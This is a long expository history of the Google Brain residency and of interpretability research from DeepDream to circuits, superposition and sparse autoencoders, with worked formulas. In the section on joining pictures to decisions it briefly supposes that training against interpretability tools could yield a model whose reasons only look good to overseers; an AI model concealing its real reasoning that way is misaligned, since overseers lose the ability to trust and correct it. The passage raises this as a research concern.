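Applicants needed a degree in a technical subject such as computer science or statistics, or equivalent experience. Google Research's web page for the programme, *Google AI Residency Program*, encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply and gave most weight to motivation. It profiles one resident who had dropped out of college to start a company and another who had studied prescription drug safety. For the 2018 class, Google took applications from October to early January, held interviews in February and March, and promised answers by early April. It also sponsored visas. None of Google's posts about the programme gives the salary.

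New residents spent two weeks on company orientation and introductory classes, then a week on a short project. Around the same time, they chose longer projects from a list or devised their own. Their mentors depended on the project, so a resident could have several mentors at once and change them as the work went on.

Colin Raffel joined the first class straight after a doctorate, mostly on machine learning for music. In *My Year at Brain*, he compares the residency to a year of a PhD without the classes. He read papers for an hour or two each morning and spent the rest of the day programming experiments. As a student he had taken great care to get the most out of a single GPU. At Brain he could run experiments on dozens or even hundreds, so he could try many more ideas and be more careless about each one.

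Raffel's first idea mostly failed. He wanted a network to learn to shorten a sequence by keeping only some of its items, and hoped it would learn on its own how letters form words and words form sentences. On a standard speech test it got about 30 per cent of the sounds wrong, while the best systems got about 17 per cent wrong. He published the result anyway, then reused the mechanism in a faster translation-style model, and a leading conference accepted that paper. He says that nobody required Brain's researchers to work on anything useful to a product. A fellow resident called Sam, evidently Samuel Schoenholz, asked Raffel which other machine learning laboratory would have let him write a paper on chemistry.

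Google neither directed the residents towards safety research nor stopped them from doing it, so their choice of subjects is informative about their own interests.

### Applications, class sizes and papers

Google took 27 of the more than 2,200 people who applied for the first residency class, or about one in 80 (Dean, 2017, *The Google Brain Team*). Brain also had 46 student interns that year. The second class had 35 residents according to *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) and 36 according to *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017).

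Google renamed the programme the Google AI Residency in late 2017 and opened it to other research groups. Google (2017) used the new name in its flyer for the 2018 intake. Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018) records that the 2018 residents worked in offices around the world. A "Google AI resident" from 2018 onwards may therefore never have worked at Brain. Meckley (2019) reported in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* that the programme had grown to nearly 100 residents from nine locations by November 2019. Google was about to let residents extend their year to 18 months.

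How the residency ended is unclear, and Google does not seem to have announced a last class. Opportunities for Africans, a website that advertises scholarships and jobs, lists a deadline of 19 December 2019 for the 2020 intake, with start dates between June and October.

The first class published quickly. Its members had submitted 21 papers after seven months, and by September 2017 Dean counted more than 40 accepted at top conferences. That count is generous if he was using the 43 publications listed in Google Research's *Google Brain Residency*. Eleven of those were workshop papers, which are easier to get accepted, and four appear only as preprints. The remaining 28 still amount to about one for each resident.

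### What the residents studied

Judging by their titles, none of the 43 publications addresses the Concrete Problems paper's agenda. Two or three are about seeing what a network is doing, such as an interactive article on how one generates handwriting. The rest are about translation, image generation, robotics, music and the theory of training.

The residents had good access to Olah, one of the paper's lead authors, since he co-wrote four of the 43 papers. But he was working on interpretability and image generation rather than on the five problems, and Amodei left for OpenAI about a month after the class arrived. A resident who wanted to study reward hacking in the autumn of 2016 would have had trouble finding a mentor at Brain who specialised in it.

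"Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning", by a resident and two colleagues, describes how a robot can learn a reward from demonstrations of a task, so that nobody has to write one by hand. The work bears on the difficulty of choosing the right objective, though its purpose was to make it easier for robots to learn.

Later classes came closer. One project from the second class, *Leave No Trace* (2018), addressed safe exploration, the fourth problem in the 2016 paper. It trained a robot in simulation to do two things, the task itself and getting back to where it started. Before each step *a* from a situation *s*, the program estimated how well the robot could still return afterwards. If

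*Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*ₘᵢₙ

where *Q* is that estimate and *Q*ₘᵢₙ a limit set by the researchers, the robot gave up the attempt and went back. A robot near a cliff would therefore turn round before it fell, and no engineer had to list cliffs among the dangers. The estimate itself comes from experience, however, so the robot may have to make some irreversible mistakes before it can recognise them.

A project from the third class dealt with unfamiliar data, the paper's fifth problem. A network trained on pictures of clothes can estimate how probable any new picture is, and a low probability ought to be a warning that the picture shows something else. In practice, most of the estimate comes from the background. A handwritten digit surrounded by black can look more probable than a real shirt. The researchers trained a second model to capture mainly the background and subtracted its estimate:

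*score*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*_background(*x*)

What remains depends mostly on the object in the picture, which makes unfamiliar pictures easier to detect.

Other residents studied adversarial examples, the speciality of Goodfellow's group. Raffel joined that group when he stayed at Brain after his residency. So the residency produced some safety research, but mainly for Google.

### Former residents at OpenAI and Anthropic

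At least five members of the first class later worked at one of the two companies.

| Former resident | Subject at Brain | Later employer | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Networks that design other networks | OpenAI | General capability; vice-president of research |
| Luke Metz | Training GANs | OpenAI | Probably general capability; technical staff |
| Samuel Schoenholz | Theory of which networks can be trained | OpenAI | Probably general capability; technical staff |
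| Melody Guan | Learning from labels by several experts | OpenAI | Safety |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | Very large networks; dividing work among processors | Anthropic | Mixed |

Zoph's research as a resident is a clear example of capability work. In "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning", he and Quoc Le used one network, the controller, to write designs for others. A program built each design, trained it and gave it a score *R*. It then adjusted the controller's weights *θ*:

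*θ* ← *θ* + *η* · (*R* − *b*) · ∂log *P*(design)/∂*θ*

Here *P* is the probability that the controller generates that design, and *b* is the average recent score. If recent designs averaged 0.90, a new one that scored 0.93 made the controller more likely to generate similar designs, and one that scored 0.88 made it less likely to. One resulting design outperformed the LSTM, the type of network used in Sutskever's translation system, on several tasks.

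Schoenholz tried to replace that kind of search with theory by calculating in advance whether a very deep network could learn. Metz made GANs more stable by training the network that produces fakes to account for how the opposing network would respond. Fortune (2026) reported that all three later joined OpenAI, left for Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026), Zoph had spent six years at Google before first joining OpenAI, so he moved in about 2022, long after his residency.

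Guan is the best example of a resident who went into safety. She came from statistics, physics and chemistry, and the residency was her first experience of deep learning or serious programming. She told Metz and Liu that she had planned to do a doctorate in statistics, but that her year at Brain led her to computer science at Stanford instead. She was later the first author of *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), an OpenAI paper on training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Her own research during the residency, seven years before that paper, had nothing to do with safety.

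Mirhoseini is harder to classify. At Brain she helped build a neural network made of many smaller, specialized networks, only a few of which run on any one input, so it can be very large without a matching increase in computation. At Anthropic she co-wrote the 2022 paper on constitutional AI. That paper is safety research, but it had about 50 authors, so her credit on it is weak evidence of how much of her time she spent on safety.

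None of the five is known to have specialised in interpretability at either company. Jason Wei, who led Google's work on getting language models to write out their reasoning, moved to OpenAI in 2023. He seems to have entered Google through a later residency class, which would make him another capability researcher from the programme.

The count is a minimum because Google published no full list of residents. Its posts and the residents' own accounts identify 22 of the first 27, and far fewer from later classes. The people who are easiest to trace also tend to be senior. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz made the news in 2026 because they were leaving a start-up valued at $12 billion, and a former resident who quietly joined a safety team would not have drawn the same attention. The table therefore doesn't show that three-fifths of all the residents who moved went into capability work.

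OpenAI had existed for six months when the first residents arrived at Google, and none of Anthropic's founders is known to have been a resident. According to Google Research (2018), many of the first class stayed at Brain and most of the others began doctorates. The residency was mainly a way into Google and academia. Residents who later joined OpenAI or Anthropic had usually spent years elsewhere first, and most had learned to do research on subjects with no direct connection to safety.

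### Other programmes

The Google Brain Residency lasted a year and accepted people in mid-career. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, a current internship scheme, takes only enrolled students, for 12 to 24 weeks. The programmer Ryan Dahl writes on his website, tinyclouds, that he applied to the residency after experimenting with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. He spent his year working on restoring old films.

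Like Google's residency, OpenAI's early programmes left the research subject open. In 2018 it offered OpenAI Fellows, a paid six-month apprenticeship in AI research, and it later ran a residency of its own. *all about ai residency*, a GitHub list by ankitshah009, places OpenAI's residency under 2022, along with an Anthropic job advertisement and programmes at Nvidia and Hugging Face. By then, AI companies commonly used residencies of six months or a year to find people who lacked the usual qualifications.

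The Anthropic Fellows Program, announced in late 2024, is specifically for AI safety research, unlike the Brain Residency. It pays fellows to spend several months working with mentors already in the field, and they can choose which safety problem to work on. Someone with Guan's background could begin such research within weeks, whereas Guan came to it after a year at Brain and a move into computer science at Stanford.

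## Interpretability research at Google Brain, 2015 to 2018

Olah spent most of his time at Google trying to find out what the neurons in a trained network respond to, which is not apparent from the weights alone. He and a few colleagues studied this by making visualizations. Others at Brain preferred statistical tests, and in 2018 some of them found that certain popular kinds of visualization revealed almost nothing about the network they were meant to explain.

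### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described how to use a network that labels pictures to generate a picture for a given label. They started from random noise and changed it little by little to raise the network's score for a label such as "banana". This did not work well until they also required the picture to resemble photographs in simple ways, such as having similar neighbouring pixels. Their picture of a dumbbell came out with an arm attached, the fault that Lewis-Kraus later reported.

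For the images that became famous, they started from an ordinary photograph and chose a whole layer instead of a label. They then changed the photograph to increase the sum of the squares of the layer's activations:

*D*(*x*) = *a*₁(*x*)² + … + *a*ₙ(*x*)²

The slope of *a*² is 2*a*, so a neuron with an activation of 4 affects the next change four times as much as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. Features the layer detects faintly become stronger. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers added strokes and ornament, and later layers added whole animals because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

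Google released the code as DeepDream, which grew into a small art movement, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018). DeepDream gave researchers a rough idea of how complex the features in each layer were, but it could not show which neurons had produced the bird or whether those neurons affected the network's labels.

DeepDream's connection to Brain is less clear than its reputation suggests. The DeepDream post does not mention Brain, and it lists Olah as a software engineering intern and the other two as software engineers.

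### How feature visualization works

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used generated pictures to study individual neurons in GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet. They credit the core idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and two colleagues in Montreal. The Google researchers made the pictures much clearer and explained why they so often went wrong.

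The procedure starts with a chosen neuron and a picture of random noise. A program works out for every pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. With a penalty for unnatural pictures, each step is

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂/∂*x* [*a*(*x*) − *λ* · *P*(*x*)]

Here *x* is the picture, *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, *P*(*x*) measures how unnatural the picture is, and *λ* sets how much that counts. As in training, *η* is the step size, but here the weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. The method is called gradient ascent because its steps go uphill, towards a higher activation.

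An invented neuron with only four pixels shows what the penalty does. Each pixel runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the activation is

*a* = 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 3*x*₄

An edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, (1, 1, −1, −1), gives an activation of 4. The stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) give 8, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so such fine stripes are rare and in practice this neuron would work as an edge detector.

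Let *P* be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, with *λ* = 2 and *η* = 0.1, and let the starting image be faint noise. Without the penalty, the first pixel goes from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. The slope of *P* at that pixel is 2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4, so with the penalty the pixel goes only to 0.1 + 0.1 × (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.32.

| Step | Picture without penalty | Activation | Picture with penalty | Activation |
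|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.4 | 2.8 | 0.32, −0.04, 0.04, −0.32 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.7 | 4.8 | 0.48, 0.04, −0.04, −0.48 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.0, −0.4, 0.4, −1.0 | 6.8 | 0.60, 0.08, −0.08, −0.60 | 3.4 |
| End | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 8.0 | 1, 0.25, −0.25, −1 | 5.5 |

Without the penalty, the procedure produces stripes that activate the neuron as strongly as possible but don't show what it usually does. Adding the penalty makes the picture change gradually from bright to dark, because the penalty blurs real edges as well as noise.

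In a real network, a picture optimised without a penalty is full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand why. They thought part of the cause was that image networks shrink a picture as it passes through the layers, which gives some pixels more influence than others and leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. They also saw a close connection with adversarial examples, the altered images that Goodfellow's group studied.

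### Remedies for the noise

Besides penalising differences between pixels, researchers can blur the picture slightly at every step. Some filters blur noise but spare most edges.

Another remedy is to shift, turn or resize the picture slightly at random before each step. In the four-pixel example, moving the stripes by one pixel gives (−1, 1, −1, 1) and an activation of −8. Moving the edge one pixel to the right gives (1, 1, 1, −1), which still has an activation of 6. So over many random shifts, the stripes cancel out and the edge keeps growing.

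Researchers can also restrict the search to pictures that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This produces the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the neuron or the second network.

The main technical advance in *Feature Visualization* was a change to the optimisation steps rather than an added penalty. Mordvintsev had found that balancing the coarse and fine patterns in each step greatly improved the pictures. Olah recognised this as ordinary gradient ascent on a picture described by waves instead of pixels, with the waves scaled so that broad shapes can grow as easily as fine texture. The researchers combined this with random shifts and rotations, and ran 2,560 steps of Adam, Kingma's training method, for most pictures.

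### What the pictures could establish

A researcher could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate a neuron most. This is easier, but if every dumbbell in the collection appears with an arm, the researcher cannot tell which of the two the neuron responds to. A picture made from noise is better evidence of cause because it contains only what raised the activation.

A single picture of what a neuron responds to can mislead. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and his co-authors generated several pictures that differed as much as possible, some had no eyes, but they all had fur. They checked this against photographs and found that the neuron responded to fur in general, and even to a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

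Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. No single description covers all three, which suggested that individual neurons were not always the right units to study. Random combinations of neurons sometimes had a clear meaning too, though less often than single neurons. The researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" among the possible combinations.

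### Distill

*Feature Visualization* came out in Distill, an online journal that Olah had launched in March 2017 with Shan Carter, a software engineer at Brain. Its articles had interactive diagrams. Carter and Olah (2017) argued that machine learning had no research journal or conference for this kind of work, partly because traditional ones could not publish such diagrams. Researchers who produced good explanations therefore got little academic credit for them.

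*Research Debt*, an essay Chris Olah and Shan Carter published in 2017, the week the journal *Distill* launched, compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Researchers who reach the top add stones to it, so the next person has further to climb. Olah and Carter hoped better explanations would make the climb easier.

The journal connected Olah with OpenAI before he moved there. OpenAI's *Distill* (2017) announced that Karpathy would join the journal's steering committee and that Brockman was contributing money. DeepMind also supported the launch.

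Distill had anonymous reviewers, but its editors belonged to a small circle and often published their own work in it, so other people had to handle those articles. Goodfellow handled *Feature Visualization*, and Justin Gilmer handled Olah's next major article. Both worked at Brain. Publication in Distill was therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone outside Google had examined the work closely.

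In July 2021 the editors of Distill stopped accepting new articles. They explained that they no longer believed in the reason for founding the journal, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and a journal did not persuade conservative ones (Distill, 2021). The bigger obstacle was the effort needed to write such articles. Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early ones, and several editors burned out.

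### Joining pictures to decisions

Feature visualization shows what activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron influenced a particular decision. Attribution methods estimate that influence. Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues combined the two in the 2018 article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

They estimated the contribution of neuron *i* to the score *y* for a label as

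*contribution* = *a*ᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ

If a neuron for floppy ears has an activation of 3, and each extra unit raises the score for "Labrador" by 0.5, its contribution is 1.5. A neuron for grass with an activation of 5 contributes nothing if changing its activation would not affect the score. The article's diagrams show the picture for each neuron beside its contribution, so a reader can see where in a photograph the network detected floppy ears and how much they contributed to the score for "Labrador".

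A single layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect, so the researchers grouped neurons that were active together and gave each group one picture. The groups applied to only one photograph and had to be recalculated for the next.

The contribution formula treats the network as if it were linear, which can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a score is the larger of two activations, 3.0 and 2.9. The formula gives the first neuron a contribution of 3.0 and the second none, but switching off the first would lower the score by only 0.1. Olah and his colleagues acknowledged that many attribution methods seemed unreliable. They trusted the formula between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they relied mainly on their experience that it gave fairly consistent results near the output.

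They also had a safety purpose. People who train a model by judging its answers may miss a bad reason behind a good answer. If they could inspect the model's reasons, they could judge those too. The article warns that training might then produce a model whose reasons only look good in the diagrams. It thanks Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety. Olah had evidently connected his research with the concerns of his 2016 co-authors while he was still at Google.

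The credits show how much Olah drew on the work of Mordvintsev, who built the first demonstrations in 2015 and originated many of the ideas. Olah generalised these ideas in 2017 and added attribution. According to Olah and Satyanarayan, Google released Lucid, the software behind the pictures, with examples that anyone could run. Researchers at other laboratories, including OpenAI, could therefore build on the work without joining Google.

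### Saliency maps that ignore the network

The most common form of attribution was the saliency map, a picture highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. The project came out of the Google AI Residency, and its co-authors included Goodfellow and Been Kim.

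In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a map looks the same whether a network was trained on medical scans with their real diagnoses or with random ones, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

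| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the slope of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses slopes at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative slopes on the way back to the pixels | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each slope by the pixel's value | Mixed |
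| Integrated gradients | Adds up slopes between a blank picture and the real one | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained filter that outlines shapes. A map that clearly outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph, not what the network learned.

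The methods with mixed results are more troublesome because their maps still looked convincing after the weights had changed. The outline of the bird remained visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label was now unrelated to the original. Multiplying the slope at each pixel by the pixel's value explains much of this. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the slope, and even a random network yields a map in the shape of the digit.

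Olah's contribution formula also multiplies an activation by a slope. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps of input pixels, and pixel values don't depend on the network's weights as its internal activations do. Their result therefore doesn't show that Olah's formula fails, but confirming the formula would take more than a convincing diagram.

Later work supports the main finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the slopes unmodified reacted to random weights. Researchers still use the test on newer kinds of network, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A map passes the test if it changes when the weights change, but it can still highlight the wrong pixels.

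### Concept vectors

A saliency map covers only one image, so it cannot show whether stripes matter to how a network classifies zebras in general. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure how much any concept the user chooses matters to a network's classification of a whole category.

The user collects pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 of them, and a set of random pictures. A program records the activations each picture produces in one layer, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. For a photograph of a zebra, the network's sensitivity to stripes is

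*S* = ∇*h* · *v*

where ∇*h* lists how much the score for "zebra" would change with each activation. In a layer of two neurons with ∇*h* = (2, −1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards stripes would make "zebra" more likely. The final score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If that holds for 90 out of 100, the score is 0.9.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and her colleagues repeated the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors made from random pictures alone. This is somewhat safer, though the paper notes that the random vectors' scores are often very close to 0.5.

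The method confirmed some expected links, such as those between red and fire engines and between huskies and dogsleds. It can also expose associations in the user's own examples. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes using a vector made from pictures of chief executives, pinstripes came first. They also applied the method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease, and found it useful where the network disagreed with a medical expert.

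A score near 1 means that stripes push almost every zebra photograph toward the label "zebra", but the push could be tiny, because the score doesn't measure its size. The method also tests only the concepts that its users choose. An engineer worried about bias can test for gender or race, but few people would think to test whether noodles affect the recognition of frying pans.

### Activation atlases

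*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert et al., 2019) presented the activation atlas, a map of the combinations of neurons that a network commonly uses. The researchers ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and, for each one, recorded the activations at one random position in a layer, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into squares, averaged the lists in each square, and used feature visualization to turn each average into a picture. One region showed animal heads, while in another, bare ground turned gradually into beaches and water. Using an atlas, the researchers also discovered that noodles affected whether the network labelled a pan a frying pan or a wok.

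An atlas for two similar labels can show how the network distinguishes them. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector that responded to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and also to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network labelled the photograph a great white shark. When they used a larger baseball, the network labelled it "baseball".

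Researchers tested ten image patches on 1,000 photographs per label, and the network switched to the wrong label they had predicted about 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network call it a wok 45 per cent of the time, and that some other patches worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence than the earlier pictures, because the researchers used the atlas to make predictions that could have been wrong. They also compared their patches with patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come just from covering part of the animal. However, they chose comparisons that looked promising, used photographs from the training set, and tested only one network. In 2017, Tom Brown, Mané and three colleagues had described computer-designed patches that fooled networks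 far more reliably. The baseball was interesting because people had worked out from the network's internal workings why it should work.

Olah and Ludwig Schubert were at OpenAI by the time the article came out in March 2019, while Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson were at Google. Johnson inspired the original idea, and Carter did most of the experiments and writing, so the atlas came largely from Google. The atlas showed which combinations of neurons were common, but not how the neurons in one layer produced those in the next. Olah's team at OpenAI studied that problem in its work on circuits.

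## From image circuits at OpenAI to language models at Anthropic

At OpenAI, Olah and his new team tried to read a network's weights directly to work out how each neuron detected what it did. As Olah had at Google, they studied GoogLeNet, now under its other name, InceptionV1, drew its neurons with feature visualization, and published in Distill. Two of his collaborators from Brain, Schubert and Carter, had also moved to OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the work, says that all the team's research on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev's early experiments.

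Reading the weights was new. The essay's credits don't make it entirely clear whether this work began at Google Brain or OpenAI, because Olah made his first attempts in 2018, the year he moved from one to the other. Most of the progress came at OpenAI, where Gabriel Goh found the first pattern that recurred across circuits and Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits.

### Features, circuits and universality

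Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, each corresponding to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these with three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

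Their car detector shows what reading a circuit means. A neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. With invented weights, its activation might be

*a* = ReLU(window above + wheel below − window below − wheel above − 1)

Each term is 1 if an earlier neuron detects that object in that place and 0 otherwise. ReLU, the fixed function in many such networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A wheel by itself gives 1 − 1 = 0, and an upside-down car gives −3, which becomes 0. Anyone who understands the circuit can also predict the effect of editing it. For instance, swapping the plus and minus signs on the four detectors would make it detect upside-down cars. Olah and colleagues considered such predictions the great advantage of circuits because they could turn out to be false.

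The most thorough evidence concerned simpler neurons that detect curves. Feature visualization produced curves, and the photographs that most activated these neurons also contained curves. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also built a replacement circuit with every weight set by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one. This is stronger evidence than any picture of a neuron because it tests whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

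The evidence for universality was much weaker, and the essay calls it anecdotal. The team had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks. But all four were trained on photographs, so the similarity may reflect what photographs contain more than how networks learn in general.

The car detector also exposed the programme's main difficulty. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They thought it saved neurons, since later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. But it makes the weights much harder for a person to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections between meanings.

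### Why image methods did not carry over to text

In December 2021, Anthropic wrote of its plan to reverse-engineer language models, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post, quotes the summary in which this line appears. The goal was the same as at OpenAI, but most of the tools needed replacing.

Feature visualization changes a picture in tiny steps, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with nothing partway between one and the next. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also has parts that image networks like InceptionV1 lacked. One is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. No single number in the list needs to mean anything, because an engineer could mix them all by a fixed rule and undo the mixing wherever a layer reads them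 without changing the model's behavior.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore began with models far smaller than any useful one. Theirs had at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. They also left out the ordinary neurons and kept only the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For the token at position *i*, a head calculates

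*output*ᵢ = ∑ⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *M* · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of numbers for an earlier token *j* (or for token *i* itself), *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token receives, and the matrix *M* determines what the head copies from it. Another matrix determines the shares, so the researchers could study where a head gets its information separately from what it does with that information.

A model with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one layer can also learn how an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 attention heads mostly copied earlier tokens, which is a crude way of using the context.

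Two layers allow a more powerful mechanism, which the researchers named the induction head. Suppose a story has mentioned Dursley, which the model splits into "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared again.

1. A head in the first layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "ley" carries a record of "Durs".
2. A head in the second layer compares the new "Durs" with these records and finds the match at "ley".
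3. The second head copies "ley" into the prediction.

The researchers tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary English doesn't help. The heads still found the earlier copies and predicted what came next. Like the hand-built curve detector, this test could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

Anthropic followed up with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which measures how much a model benefits from a longer context by subtracting its average error at the 50th token from its average error at the 500th. A model whose error falls from 2.8 to 2.4 scores −0.4. Induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which this score suddenly improved. In large models, this is only a correlation, so it does not establish that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

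In 2023 Olah reported that a software bug had affected one diagram in the 2021 paper, and that some of the induction heads also relied on a head that reads several preceding tokens. The basic mechanism still held, but even a two-layer model was more complicated than it had seemed. The bigger gap was in understanding the ordinary neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a standard Transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues had found few with a clear meaning, and suspected that superposition was the reason.

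### Superposition with five features and two dimensions

Anthropic built a network small enough to show superposition happening. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), whose first author was again Nelson Elhage, describes a model that has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The list *x* holds the strengths of the five features. *W* turns them into two numbers, giving each feature a direction on a plane, and *W*ᵀ turns the two numbers back into five. Training reduces the squared error between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

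If all five features are usually active, the model represents only the two most important ones, at right angles. As the features become sparser, meaning inactive more often, the model first represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions, and then all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A pentagon built by hand shows why this works. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If every direction has length 1.203 and *b* is −0.447 for each feature, the output is as follows.

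| Active features, each at strength 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, it adds 1.203² × cos 72° ≈ 0.447 to each of its neighbours. The negative *b* cancels this exactly, and ReLU removes the negative values elsewhere. Recovery is perfect at full strength, but a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear, and feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, seems to be present.

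Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active half the time, 84 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. The share falls to 20 per cent if each is active a tenth of the time, and to 2 per cent if each is active a hundredth of the time. Most features of language are rarely active. Few sentences, for example, are about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about generalising from its small model, and presents superposition as likely in real networks but neat shapes like the pentagon as much less certain.

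### Sparse autoencoders

If a model packs many features into few numbers, a second network may be able to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* from a model, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and rebuilds *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* ∑ᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

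The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder tends to use only a few at once. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature.

In the pentagon, the penalty can both help and mislead. Suppose the directions have length 1 and the activation points along direction 2. Feature 2 at strength 1 would produce it, but so would features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The totals are 1 and 3.24, so the penalty selects feature 2 alone, which would be wrong if features 1 and 3 were active together.

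The idea came from outside Brain and OpenAI. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the same kind of trade-off to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, thanks Olshausen for his interest in their work. Anthropic was not the only group to apply the method to language models in 2023.

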